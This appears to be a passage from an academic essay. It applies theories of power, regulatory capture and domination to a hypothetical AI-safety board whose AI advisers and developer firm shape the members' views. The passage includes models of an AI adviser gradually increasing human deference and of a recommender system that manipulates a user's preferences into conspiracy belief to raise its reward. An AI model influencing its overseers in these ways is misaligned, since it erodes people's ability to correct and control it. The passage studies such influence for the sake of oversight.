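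One source of evidence is a comparison with similar places, such as Crenson's cities. Another is what people do when the power over them weakens. Lukes takes this idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who observed that people may profess one view of the world in normal times and act on another in unusual times. Gramsci's example was the Church, which suffered great losses when the French Revolution cut off its contact with the faithful. Lukes adds the example of how Czechs reacted when the state relaxed its controls in 1968.

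Evidence can also come from normal times, if people have chances to escape a subordinate position. In India, lower castes often adopted vegetarianism, teetotalism and Brahmin rituals in order to rise, although the caste system in theory forbade it. This is evidence against some observers' view that the system rested on values all castes shared. But people who climb a hierarchy may accept it, so Lukes gives more weight to the mass conversions of Untouchables to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which offered them equality. He thinks such evidence can support a counterfactual but never prove it.

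The board might offer a comparable opportunity if the firm suspended its courses and postings for a year. If the members' views moved back towards those of similar experts outside, the firm's influence had probably been maintaining the difference. If their views didn't move, that would show much less, because the members might have reached them independently, or the influence might have become strong enough to last without renewal.

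Overdetermination is another problem, as when the expected resistance of either of two firms would be enough to silence a member. Suppose the board uses two AI advisers. A warning from either raises the probability of a block from 0.2 to 0.6, and a second warning adds nothing. When both warn, removing one leaves the probability at 0.6, so M is zero for each. Removing both lowers it to 0.2, so their joint M is 0.4. If both advisers run on the same company's model, an auditor who switches them off one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though the company has considerable power over the board.

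The auditor should therefore also test combinations. The auditor can then divide the joint 0.4 between the advisers by averaging what each adds over the possible speaking orders. Each adds 0.4 if it speaks first and nothing if it speaks second, so each gets 0.2. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable convention for dividing power, but it can't show which warning the members listened to.

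### How deference accumulates

Dahl's formula measures power at one time, but in case 5 the adviser's power grows with use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser that can only talk and whose messages change how much a person relies on it. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway.

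With the board's figures, if members block a system whenever they follow a recommendation to block it, then 0.6 = (1 − ε) × 0.2 + ε × 1, which gives ε = 0.5. They follow the adviser half the time, but M is only 0.4 because they would sometimes have blocked the system anyway. The gap is much larger for a stricter board that also follows the adviser half the time but would have blocked 90% of systems on its own. It blocks 95% when the adviser recommends blocking, so M is only 0.05. If the adviser started recommending approval instead, the same board would block only 45%. Dahl's measure can therefore understate an adviser's power when the board would usually have made the recommended decision anyway.

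The share changes from one round to the next by this rule:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how much reliance fades each round. Growth slows as ε approaches 1, because less independent behaviour remains. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

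With η = 0.01 and no fading, each round removes 1% of the board's remaining independence. Starting from zero, the share lost after t rounds is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which is about 0.5 after 69 rounds and 0.63 after 100, or about two years of weekly meetings. By then, a board that would have blocked 20% of systems on its own blocks about 71% when the adviser recommends blocking, and M is about 0.51. With fading at δ = 0.01, the share lost reaches about 0.43 after 100 rounds and never exceeds 0.5. These rates are illustrative, not estimated from a real board, but they show how changes too small to notice at any one meeting can add up.

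### Power as what a person can guarantee

Oberman measures a person's own power by the best result they can guarantee, whatever the adviser says. The calculation assumes that the person chooses the best plan for some goal and that the adviser sends the messages that damage it most. In Oberman's simplest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy task worth nothing. Alone, they would always choose the hard task. If they follow an adviser's messages with probability ε, the adviser could divert them to the easy task that often, so they can guarantee only 1 − ε per round. After 100 rounds at the rate above, this is about 0.37.

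The adviser's power is how far it could change what would have happened without it. Suppose it always recommends the hard task. The person then gets the full 1 every round, and M is zero because they would have done the same thing alone. But the guarantee is still 0.37, because the adviser could change its recommendations later. This fits Lukes's later view that power is a capacity its holder may never use, and Oberman relates it to the republican idea of domination.

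In Oberman's view, the model covers the first two faces of power. The share of behaviour that follows advice corresponds to Dahl's definition, and the shrinking guarantee corresponds to control of the agenda. The second match seems looser, because leaving an item off an agenda removes an option, whereas in the model the guarantee shrinks because people defer, even though they keep all their options.

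The definition of the guarantee can still cover this case. Suppose one in ten released systems proves dangerous, and the members value each system at 1 if it is safe or they withdraw it in time, and at 0 otherwise. A fully independent board can guarantee an average of 1 if it has the power to withdraw systems, but only 0.9 if it doesn't. This difference exists even if no member has ever proposed a withdrawal, so the guarantee can reflect an exclusion for which M is zero. The investigator still has to know which powers the board might have had.

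The model does not cover the third face because Oberman measures the person's losses against their original goal and leaves changes in goals to future work. The members in case 4 might follow no advice, so that ε is zero, and be able to guarantee everything they now want, but the model would not represent the fact that they used to want something else.

The results also depend on several simplifying assumptions:

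- The adviser can recommend anything that the person might do alone. If it could recommend only one option and preferred the other, more deference would reduce its power.
- When people don't follow the advice, they ignore its content. A driver who hears an unexpected turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route does not fit the model. Neither does a board member who rejects a recommendation but learns from the argument for it.
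- People's ability to act alone stays the same. Oberman acknowledges that it really declines with disuse, which would add to the loss.
- A single number describes all deference, although a board might follow its adviser on statistics but not on law.
- Reliance grows with how strongly a message encourages it, whether or not the advice is good.

Oberman calls the growth rule a deliberate caricature. The last assumption matters most for case 5. The model treats earned trust and flattery alike, so a high ε shows how much power the adviser has but not whether the members are wrong to give it.

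### Whose preferences should judge the result

When an influence changes what people want, anyone who judges the result has to decide whether their earlier or later preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) takes up this problem, treating a person's preferences as part of the situation that an AI system can change. Under its definition, a system influences preferences if they develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. This is the same comparison as Lukes's relevant counterfactual, but applied to what people want.

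In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows them to him, he will come to believe them and want more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new preferences. The total over three rounds is 100, so a system that maximizes his total satisfaction, scored by the preferences he has in each round, will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

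Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count:

| Preferences that count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | Only the changed person judges, so nothing counts against the change |
| Those the person had at the start | The system may lock in old views, or make the person miserable in serving them |
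| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system has no reason to help the person develop better ones, and harmful influence remains possible |
| Those at each moment, if they develop exactly as they would have without the system | This is so strict that the system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Those the person has now, looking only one step ahead | The system is less capable, and may still offer clickbait that pays off at once and does harm later |
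| One set that somebody has selected as correct | Somebody has to justify the selection, and pursuing those preferences may still change them |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The third option can still give a system a reason to change people, as another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he succeeds and discovers that he hates life as a poet. The system goes on encouraging him because only his original preferences count.

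The choice also matters for the board. The firm's courses in case 4 may have been a great success if judged by the members' final preferences. Members judging by their original preferences might object to the courses, but they could also object to the sound argument in case 6, which made members who had wanted quick releases want slower ones. Under the last option, the adviser could change testing only in ways that members would approve of whichever view they came to hold, which would rule out nearly every change.

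Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. The courses and the argument could likewise shift the members' preferences by the same amount and leave them equally satisfied. We could not then distinguish the two cases by measuring the size of any change.

The comparison with doing nothing is also difficult to apply to an adviser who writes the agenda. A board could hardly work without an agenda, and if somebody else wrote the agenda, that person's influence would become part of the baseline. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction can be hard to define in practice. They also assume that we know a person's preferences and how they would change, which nobody fully does. They argue, fairly, that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the question of whose preferences should count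 remains even with perfect information. In their view, designers have to either be cautious, which may rule out useful help, or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

### Later proposals

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that doing nothing always satisfies the last option in the table, so a system that follows it may never do anything useful. They consider some influence on preferences unavoidable and propose limiting it instead. They describe people as having preferences at several levels, from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. They would limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, how much conflict it may create between these levels, and how much people may regret what happened when they look back with the preferences they have at the end.

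The test of regret, like the search for regret in conversations with Claude, would miss members who have fully adopted the firm's outlook. The test of conflict might detect the change earlier. If a member has begun to favour quick releases but still values public safety above everything else, a questionnaire might reveal the conflict between that preference and the member's values. The conflict will disappear if the courses later change those values too.

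Protecting old preferences can also keep people from adapting to new conditions. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate populations in which everyone has an AI assistant that stores an estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. Suppose new conditions call for a value of 1 on some scale, the user has reached 0.5, and the assistant's estimate is still 0. If experience closes 10% of the gap to 1 each round, it moves the user up by 0.05. If the assistant also closes 10% of the gap to its estimate, it moves the user back down by 0.05, so the user stays at 0.5 until the assistant updates its estimate.

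Tomašev and colleagues conclude that an assistant that adapts too slowly can lock people into outdated values, and that a more adaptive one may be preferable. They also describe a trap in which user and assistant agree so closely that the user keeps trusting the assistant while both lose touch with changing conditions. Similarly, an adviser who sticks to the opinions board members held in their first year might delay the board's response to a new kind of danger. The paper's result comes from simulated people whose values are points in space, so it shows how lock-in could happen but doesn't measure how likely it is.

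The same paper mentions a compromise by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who would combine a person's past, present and expected future values, giving each a weight. This avoids relying only on the values from one stage of life. But somebody has to choose the weights, and any weight on future values may give an adviser a reason to change those values.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that to decide which changes in people's moral preferences should count, we need to understand what caused them as well as when they happened. Preferences may shift for legitimate reasons, such as working out what one thinks, and may also vary at random. On the board, two members who have come to accept shorter tests could give identical answers to a questionnaire, even if one was persuaded by a sound argument and the other changed views after two years among friendly colleagues at the firm. An investigator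 would therefore have to find out what happened during the courses and postings, including whether members saw evidence against the firm's view and what happened to those who disagreed with it.

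## Shared outlook and missing issues in regulatory bodies

Real regulators also spend years among people from the firms they supervise. Researchers usually study how this affects them as a question of regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The best-known economic theory of capture, George Stigler's from 1971, was about firms that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think that most recent complaints concern "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They call capture weak if the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new system.

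People suspected that regulators come to think like the regulated long before there was a theory of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission supervising the railroads satisfied the public, and that the older it got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Later writers often cited this letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that an interested observer predicted capture.

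### Cultural capture among bank supervisors

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) tries to explain how regulators could adopt an industry's view without selling their decisions. He studied the federal agencies that supervised American finance in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. The Federal Reserve let banks expand into the securities business. All four main banking agencies relaxed the rules on how much capital banks had to hold against complex financial products. The Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own models to calculate their capital. Several of these policies met strong opposition at the time.

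Kwak calls his explanation cultural capture because the influence it describes works through understandings of the world that people share but seldom state. The three channels of this influence are identity, status and relationships.

Regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as members of their own group. In experiments, people favour their own group even when they were assigned to it at random. Bank supervisors had good reason to see bankers as part of their group. Many of them worked inside the large banks they supervised, and people moved between agencies and industry so often that Kwak describes the two sides as "really the same people, only at different points in their careers". Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. In 2010, a team setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau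 visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the bank regulator they worked for.

Until Congress created that bureau, no federal agency's main task was to protect bank customers. The existing regulators looked after economic growth, inflation, the deposit insurance fund and the soundness of banks, so people who wanted to protect borrowers rarely joined them. Kwak contrasts them with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits probably arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. His point is about how supervisors saw themselves, but the lack of such an agency also affected the agenda, because no office had the main job of taking up complaints about unfair lending, much as the invented board's agenda form has no place for withdrawals.

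Status matters because people tend to adopt the ideas of those they admire, even on subjects unrelated to the reason they admire them. Kwak mentions a culture in which great turtle hunters are listened to more than other people. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and by the 1990s they also had the support of leading economists. The old capital rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The proposed alternative relied on statistical models that had famous supporters but had been tested little in practice. A supervisor who could not follow the mathematics still had to choose, and it was not foolish to trust the famous economists, so the effect of status is hard to separate from a reasonable respect for expertise.

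Relationships make it harder to act against someone's interests. Financial firms had enough staff to keep visiting regulators after the public had lost interest. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, estimated that over 90% of its 475 meetings in the previous five months had been with larger institutions or corporations. Regulators outside finance have such relationships too. An employee of the federal agency that inspected offshore oil platforms from Lake Charles, Louisiana, said almost all its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. Some had been friends with industry staff all their lives.

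None of these channels requires a bribe, a lie or concealment. Kwak imagines a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school as the regulator, earns several times as much, and whose children attend the same school as the regulator's. The lawyer could give the bank's honest opinion in a publicly announced meeting, and the regulator might still trust it more than the same opinion from a stranger. Kwak is sure that sophisticated interest groups cultivate such ties on purpose, but the ties could have some effect even if nobody cultivated them. Many definitions of manipulation would miss these ties for the same reasons they may miss the courses and postings in case 4.

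Relationships with industry can influence regulators without changing their opinions, although Kwak's label suggests that regulators come to believe what the industry believes. A supervisor who thinks a bank is taking too much risk may say nothing because speaking up would make next month's meetings unpleasant. This supervisor resembles the silent members in case 3. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whom Kwak quotes, thought that regulators often cooperate with firms because they want to avoid conflict at work.

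### How to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too readily. They ask anyone who claims it to provide three things:

1. an account of the public interest that is clear enough for someone else to show that it is mistaken;
2. evidence that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest;
3. evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

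Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture as to any other kind, and neither a motive nor a benefit to the industry is enough to meet it. They think the closest case is the way the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now-defunct US agency, regulated airlines' entry into the market, but even there they find the third part of the standard hard to prove. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, calls the definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so difficult to identify. Engstrom (2013) also warns that arguments about capture depend on a difficult counterfactual.

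One of Kwak's own examples shows how hard the standard is to meet. In 1992 Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she said broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a regulation that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that only South Dakota, where Citibank had located its credit card business, could limit them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. This looks like capture, but as Kwak acknowledges, freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules might reduce the cost of credit, and the regulator might have reached its conclusion simply by interpreting the statute.

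Kwak also accepts that the financial crisis does not prove the earlier policies were bad, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Other decisions are harder to defend. A 1994 law covered certain home loans whatever kind of institution made them, yet the Federal Reserve chose not to examine nonbank lenders. The Office of Thrift Supervision let the lender IndyMac backdate new capital, which made it look healthier than it was. These examples come closer to meeting the first requirement, because a researcher can compare the agencies' conduct with the law or their own rules without a general theory of how much regulation is good for the public.

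The second requirement is easier to meet, since for years policy moved in the direction the banks wanted. The cultural version has most difficulty with the third. Regulators may have supported free financial markets because they found the arguments convincing, and on some questions the industry may have been right. In Kwak's account, identity, status and relationships make it easier to accept beliefs that already have plausible justifications. He therefore expects that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture determined the outcome. In a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully concedes the problem and describes regulatory decisions as "always overdetermined". A sound argument and a friendly relationship might each have been enough to persuade a regulator, just as a warning from either AI adviser was enough for the invented board.

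An investigator can still look for evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. If regulators accepted an argument on its merits, equally expert people without ties to the industry should have found it about as convincing, and the regulators should have taken an equally good argument from a consumer group just as seriously. In 2003 the Comptroller's office proposed two rules that would override more state laws, and it received over 2,700 letters. Most letters other than form letters opposed the rules, including a majority from every category of respondent except one group within the banking industry. The agency made some changes but kept its central position. It had therefore heard the opposing arguments, but the letters cannot show whether it rejected them for good reasons.

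The requirement of intent creates a different problem for oversight. Suppose the firm in case 4 started its courses only because board members had asked for technical training, and the members' outlook then gradually changed. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition this would not be capture, however much it harmed the public. They accept that their standard may miss real cases, because they think false diagnoses are currently far more common. That is sensible for scholars who accuse named agencies, but a board deciding whether to allow another posting does not need to prove capture and could reasonably act on weaker evidence. Kwak similarly warns that rules against material self-interest protect regulators from bribery but not from other influences.

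### What experts reported about AI policy

Evidence on AI regulation comes partly from people who have watched companies try to influence it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, conducted 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at organisations in the European Union or the United Kingdom. The interviewer asked what goals AI regulation should have and what companies wanted from it, then showed the experts a table of ways in which industry can influence policy. The experts could add to the table, and said which mechanisms were most relevant at the time. These came up most often:

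| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies emphasise some problems, data or ways of framing a question over others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby policymakers or meet them directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who may then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or choose what to release | 9 |
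| Status | Policymakers favour the views of people with high standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or what they publish | 7 |

Some of the examples of agenda-setting fit the second face of power well. An AI ethics researcher said that attention to text and image generation lets police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. The same researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated images as the main test of ethics, when AI raises larger questions about jobs, inequality and democratic control. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than their opponents. Another expert thought this can exclude groups with a stake in what is really a political question.

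But Wei and colleagues define agenda-setting more broadly than the second face, and include companies' claims that regulation would help China win an AI race. An executive who makes this claim to senators is arguing openly, even if the argument is bad. The 15 interviews therefore don't show how many experts had seen an issue kept from a decision.

The interviews contain less evidence of a shared outlook. One expert said that elected officials may echo the views of a "cool tech CEO" because they want to be close to such people. Another said that governments often defer heavily to anything that looks like an industry consensus. Yet no expert suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak's bank supervisors had with banks. This may be because there were few AI regulators, since none of the three jurisdictions was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Most experts did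 not think that American policy reflected capture at that point, though many worried about the industry's influence. The majority feared that this influence would lead to weak regulation or none, which would be corrosive capture.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and showing them a list of mechanisms may have encouraged them to mention what was on it. An expert's opinion that a channel is important also does not show that it changed any decision. Dahl made the same complaint about the early studies of ruling elites. Nearly all the experts wanted AI regulation to prevent harm, but they suggested 14 different goals in total and would probably struggle to agree on the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require.

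Wei and colleagues also did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. This avoided a conflict of interest, but it gave the companies no chance to respond. Some experts offered explanations that the companies themselves might have given. One thought that some firms sincerely want to protect public health and safety. Another suggested that firms may pay for technical staff in government because badly designed rules are bad for business.

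### Who speaks at hearings

Official records provide evidence that depends less on experts' impressions. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people gave 15 hours of testimony, and Leach reports that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. In Leach's analysis, they used familiar stories about technology and progress to argue for particular kinds of regulation, and dismissed alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

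Anybody can check who testified, but the effect of the testimony is more open to dispute. Leach is openly critical of the AI industry, and another reader might read some of the same passages as ordinary arguments about costs. Committees also invite their own witnesses, so a one-sided list may reflect the senators' existing views as well as the industry's influence.

Leach takes an earlier example from the legal scholar Ari Waldman that shows more clearly how a definition can limit an agenda. Waldman found that technology executives presented privacy as a matter of users' control in every one of more than fifteen hearings before the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020. If privacy means control, the natural remedy is to give users more choices about their data, and limits on how much data companies may collect are less likely to come up. The executives could honestly say they cared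 about privacy. Waldman found the same understanding of privacy at the Federal Trade Commission, whose guidance frequently incorporated the industry's practices. This is some evidence that the industry's view of privacy had spread to a regulator, although officials may also have considered those practices adequate.

In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry, according to a count cited by one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. This gives companies more opportunity to build the relationships Kwak describes. But companies also have to comply with the rules and know how their systems work, so an equal share of meetings for every group is not obviously the right baseline.

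People who want more regulation of AI and people who want less both worry about capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), classifies how large AI companies control the narrative and influence regulation, and looks to campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries for ways to resist them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that hurrying to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture, because lawmakers depend on the dominant companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator partly for fear of capture, though it expects pressure from doctors, lawyers, media companies and others as well as from the technology industry. People who want more regulation would look for capture in missing rules, while those who want less would look for it in rules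 that should not exist. Until they agree on what the public interest requires, they may disagree about whether a policy results from capture or prevents it.

### Movement of staff and the shortage of expertise

Job moves between government and AI companies are easier to document than changes in outlook. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Dean Ball to lead a new policy team. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) describes him as the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan. By October OpenAI had hired at least three former Trump administration officials, and Anthropic had appointed at least two that year, one of them to its board, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (东方财富网, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Democrats have made similar moves, which *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) lists for the Revolving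 Door Project, a campaign group. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), written for the same group, argues that such hiring helps the industry obtain lax regulation and lucrative contracts.

A list of hires cannot show whether anyone's views changed in office, because companies may recruit people who already agree with them. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study said that industry can support academics whose sincere beliefs happen to suit it and has no need to pay them to change their minds. Even if someone's stance changes after a job move, their views may not have. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. New colleagues may have changed his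 outlook, or he may have been doing what founders normally do for their companies.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that government service regularly turns officials towards industry. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined the careers of 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. This weakens the simple explanation that job offers tempt officials to favour industry. It does not rule out Kwak's account of identity, though, because an official who has always expected to work in technology may see the companies' staff as colleagues from the first day.

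Lack of expertise can draw regulators towards the industry's outlook even if none of them wants a job there. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more, and warns that leaving companies as the only judges of regulatory knowledge creates the conditions for "informational capture". An agency may accept the industry's explanations because they are the only detailed ones it has. Many of them will be correct, but without its own specialists the agency will find it hard to tell which ones are wrong or what they leave out.

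Researchers could still collect evidence about new AI regulators that no one can now obtain about the bank supervisors of the 1990s. They could ask recruits who have not yet had much contact with companies how long safety tests should last and which issues the agency should take up. They could then repeat the questions every year and put them to similar specialists outside the agency. If the answers changed mainly among staff who worked closely with industry, that contact would be a likely cause, especially if the agency had assigned people to that work at random. The answers would also show which issues staff had stopped listing, but researchers would have to examine the evidence on each issue to find out whether staff had been right to drop it.

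## When power over an overseer is legitimate

A company can legitimately have power over a regulator's outlook, because everyone who runs, teaches or advises a board has some power over its agenda or its members' preferences. A chair who fills a two-hour meeting with twelve items keeps a thirteenth off the agenda. A good teacher changes what pupils find interesting. An expert adviser may do both, and most boards would work badly without one. A test that counted all such power as abuse would rule out competent help, so it needs a standard for when power is legitimate.

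In 2005, Lukes stopped defining power over others as harmful and listed kinds that can benefit the people subject to them. Conductors and sports coaches, for example, give orders that the group needs in order to perform. Lukes also cites the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, who calls power "transformative" when it increases the other person's own abilities, as the power of parents, therapists and masters of apprentices can. Lukes now uses "domination" only for power that makes people less free to live as their "own nature and judgment dictate", in Spinoza's phrase.

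That idea is difficult to apply to a board, because an influence may have shaped the judgement its members now follow. The political scientist Ian Shapiro argues that domination arises only from the illegitimate exercise of power. Lukes replies that this fails if legitimacy depends on prevailing beliefs, since people may come to regard those who dominate them as legitimate. A useful standard therefore can't rest only on what the overseer currently thinks of the influence. Philosophers have proposed several standards that try to avoid this problem.

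### Real interests

Lukes's own standard is whether power works against the real interests of the people subject to it. As with other counterfactuals, the evidence is what people choose when the power weakens. Lukes mentions the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's description of women's development groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members soon stopped valuing traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them.

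Nelson Polsby had raised the main objection to this approach in 1963. If analysts may decide what a class's real interests are, he argued, they can accuse its members of "false class consciousness" whenever the members disagree, and no evidence can prove the analysts wrong. Someone who favours long safety tests could likewise claim that board members who favour short ones have lost sight of their real interests, and treat their denials as further evidence that they have been misled.

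Lukes answers that people identify their own interests by choosing under relative autonomy. The critic of the board has to predict what members would choose without the firm's influence. That prediction could be wrong, which answers the complaint that no evidence could count against the claim. It answers the complaint of paternalism less fully, as Benton, an early critic of Lukes, pointed out. An observer still has to judge how people would choose in conditions that may never exist, and explain why those conditions matter more than others. The observer must also decide when enough of the power has gone, and whether somebody else's influence has replaced it. For example, board members who stopped attending the firm's courses might start attending a campaign group's. Lukes accepts that the evidence from India is compelling only if no third party was putting pressure on the women.

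Another critic, Bradshaw, thought that this reasoning led towards a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena", in which people choose without any influence from others. Requiring only "relative autonomy" reduces this problem, since the researcher has to remove only the power in question. But a board member's views on risk may come partly from the firm's courses, from colleagues who also attended them and from a professor who once worked for the firm. It is not obvious how many of these influences the researcher should remove.

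Another complaint is that talk of false consciousness is condescending. The political scientist Colin Hay objected to its picture of an ivory-tower academic who sees interests that ordinary people miss. Lukes replies that the term need only refer to a power to mislead, which never works completely and includes censorship and disinformation as well as subtler methods. That seems right, since board members who read only the adviser's summaries can miss what the summaries leave out without being fools.

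In 2005 Lukes also conceded that what counts as a real interest depends on the purpose and framework of an explanation, which the researcher has to justify. His example is Gary's steelworkers, who had to trade clean air against jobs. In a framework of choice under constraints, their best interest was to have both, which would have required pollution controls throughout the United States so that no town lost out by acting alone. He also allows that one person's interests can conflict. A believer who refuses life-saving treatment on religious grounds has an interest both in staying alive and in living by the faith. These concessions are sensible, but they partly revive Polsby's objection, because two researchers with different frameworks may attribute different real interests to the same people.

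The problem is smaller for an official body, because the law gives it a purpose. We can ask what the members would decide, given that purpose, if they had formed their views independently of the firm, without working out what would make their own lives go well. This also avoids a problem with applying Lukes's standard directly to officials, since postings at the firm might serve a member's personal interests well, by providing interesting work and perhaps a job later, while harming the public that the board is supposed to protect. But laws often describe purposes vaguely. If the board must ensure "safe and timely" releases, people who disagree about how much delay is justified will also disagree about what the law requires.

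Under this standard, members defending the firm's influence could produce a record of what they thought before it began and explain which evidence changed their minds. Outsiders challenging it would need a comparison, such as the decisions of similar experts who had little contact with the firm. They should also write down beforehand which results would count against their accusation. Polsby's objection has much less force against critics who have done this.

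### Control over the power

Another approach is to judge power by who controls it, whatever it is used for. Philosophers in the republican tradition of political thought define domination as being subject to a power to interfere that one does not control. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Philip Pettit applies this definition to the state, which protects people's freedom partly by coercing them. He argues that this coercion does not dominate citizens insofar as they share equally in controlling those in power.

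Treating people well is not enough to make power over them legitimate. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143*, an article in an Italian business newspaper, illustrates this with a well-treated slave, an employee whom the boss favours and a creator whom an algorithm rewards. All three depend on a power that could be used against them without explanation. In an earlier book that the article quotes, Pettit wrote that interference is arbitrary to the extent that nothing compels the interferer to follow the "interests and ideas" of the people affected.

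Under this standard, a power can therefore be illegitimate even if nobody has used it. Aytac (2021) notes in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that, for Pettit, the mere existence of arbitrary power over people is enough for domination. An adviser whose recommendations have always been excellent would still dominate a board that could neither correct nor replace it. Oberman's measure of what a person can guarantee reflects the same concern.

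An investigator checking whether the board controls its adviser would first list the ways the adviser could mislead members or keep something from them. For each one, the investigator would ask who could notice it, object to it or reverse the result without relying on the adviser. A legal right to dismiss the adviser isn't enough. If no member knows how to prepare an agenda or read a safety test, using that right would stop the board's work, and the adviser would know this. As evidence of their control, members could point to occasions when they overruled the adviser and carried out their own decision. With the board's prior agreement, an auditor could also insert a known error into one briefing, see whether anyone caught it, and correct it before any vote.

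The control also has to extend beyond the members, because the public lives with their decisions. An outside scientist whose evidence the adviser has omitted should be able to appeal to somebody other than the adviser. The firm has a claim too, because the board can block its products, so the standard can't be used to keep the firm out altogether. A developer that appeals against a decision is contesting a power that others hold over it, which republicans should welcome. But they would ask whether its courses and postings give it a larger share of control than other affected people have.

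An expert's power can meet this standard, because people can control experts without matching their knowledge. Patients can't check a surgeon's work during an operation, but it seems strange to call them all dominated when they can get a second opinion, look up a record of results or complain to a licensing body. These checks have to be independent. If the board's second opinion comes from another copy of the same AI model, it will probably miss the same problems as the adviser.

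Whoever controls the adviser also has power. If four of the seven members can dismiss it, they can also tell it what to leave out, and the other three depend on the majority's restraint. A court might protect the minority, but the court would need a check as well. Democratic states face the same problem, since a large enough group of citizens could always combine against the rest. Republicans do not accept the goodwill of the powerful as a sufficient safeguard.

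Pettit's answer to the problem for the state is equal control, though critics doubt that it can remove domination completely. For an oversight body, a partial answer may be good enough. The board can dismiss the adviser, an auditor can inspect the adviser's files, and a legislature can replace the auditor or the board. These bodies could still collude, but more people would have to agree to it and more people could expose it. On this view, domination is a matter of degree, and a board can reduce it, though this is less satisfying in theory than eliminating it.

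### Approval that the power produced

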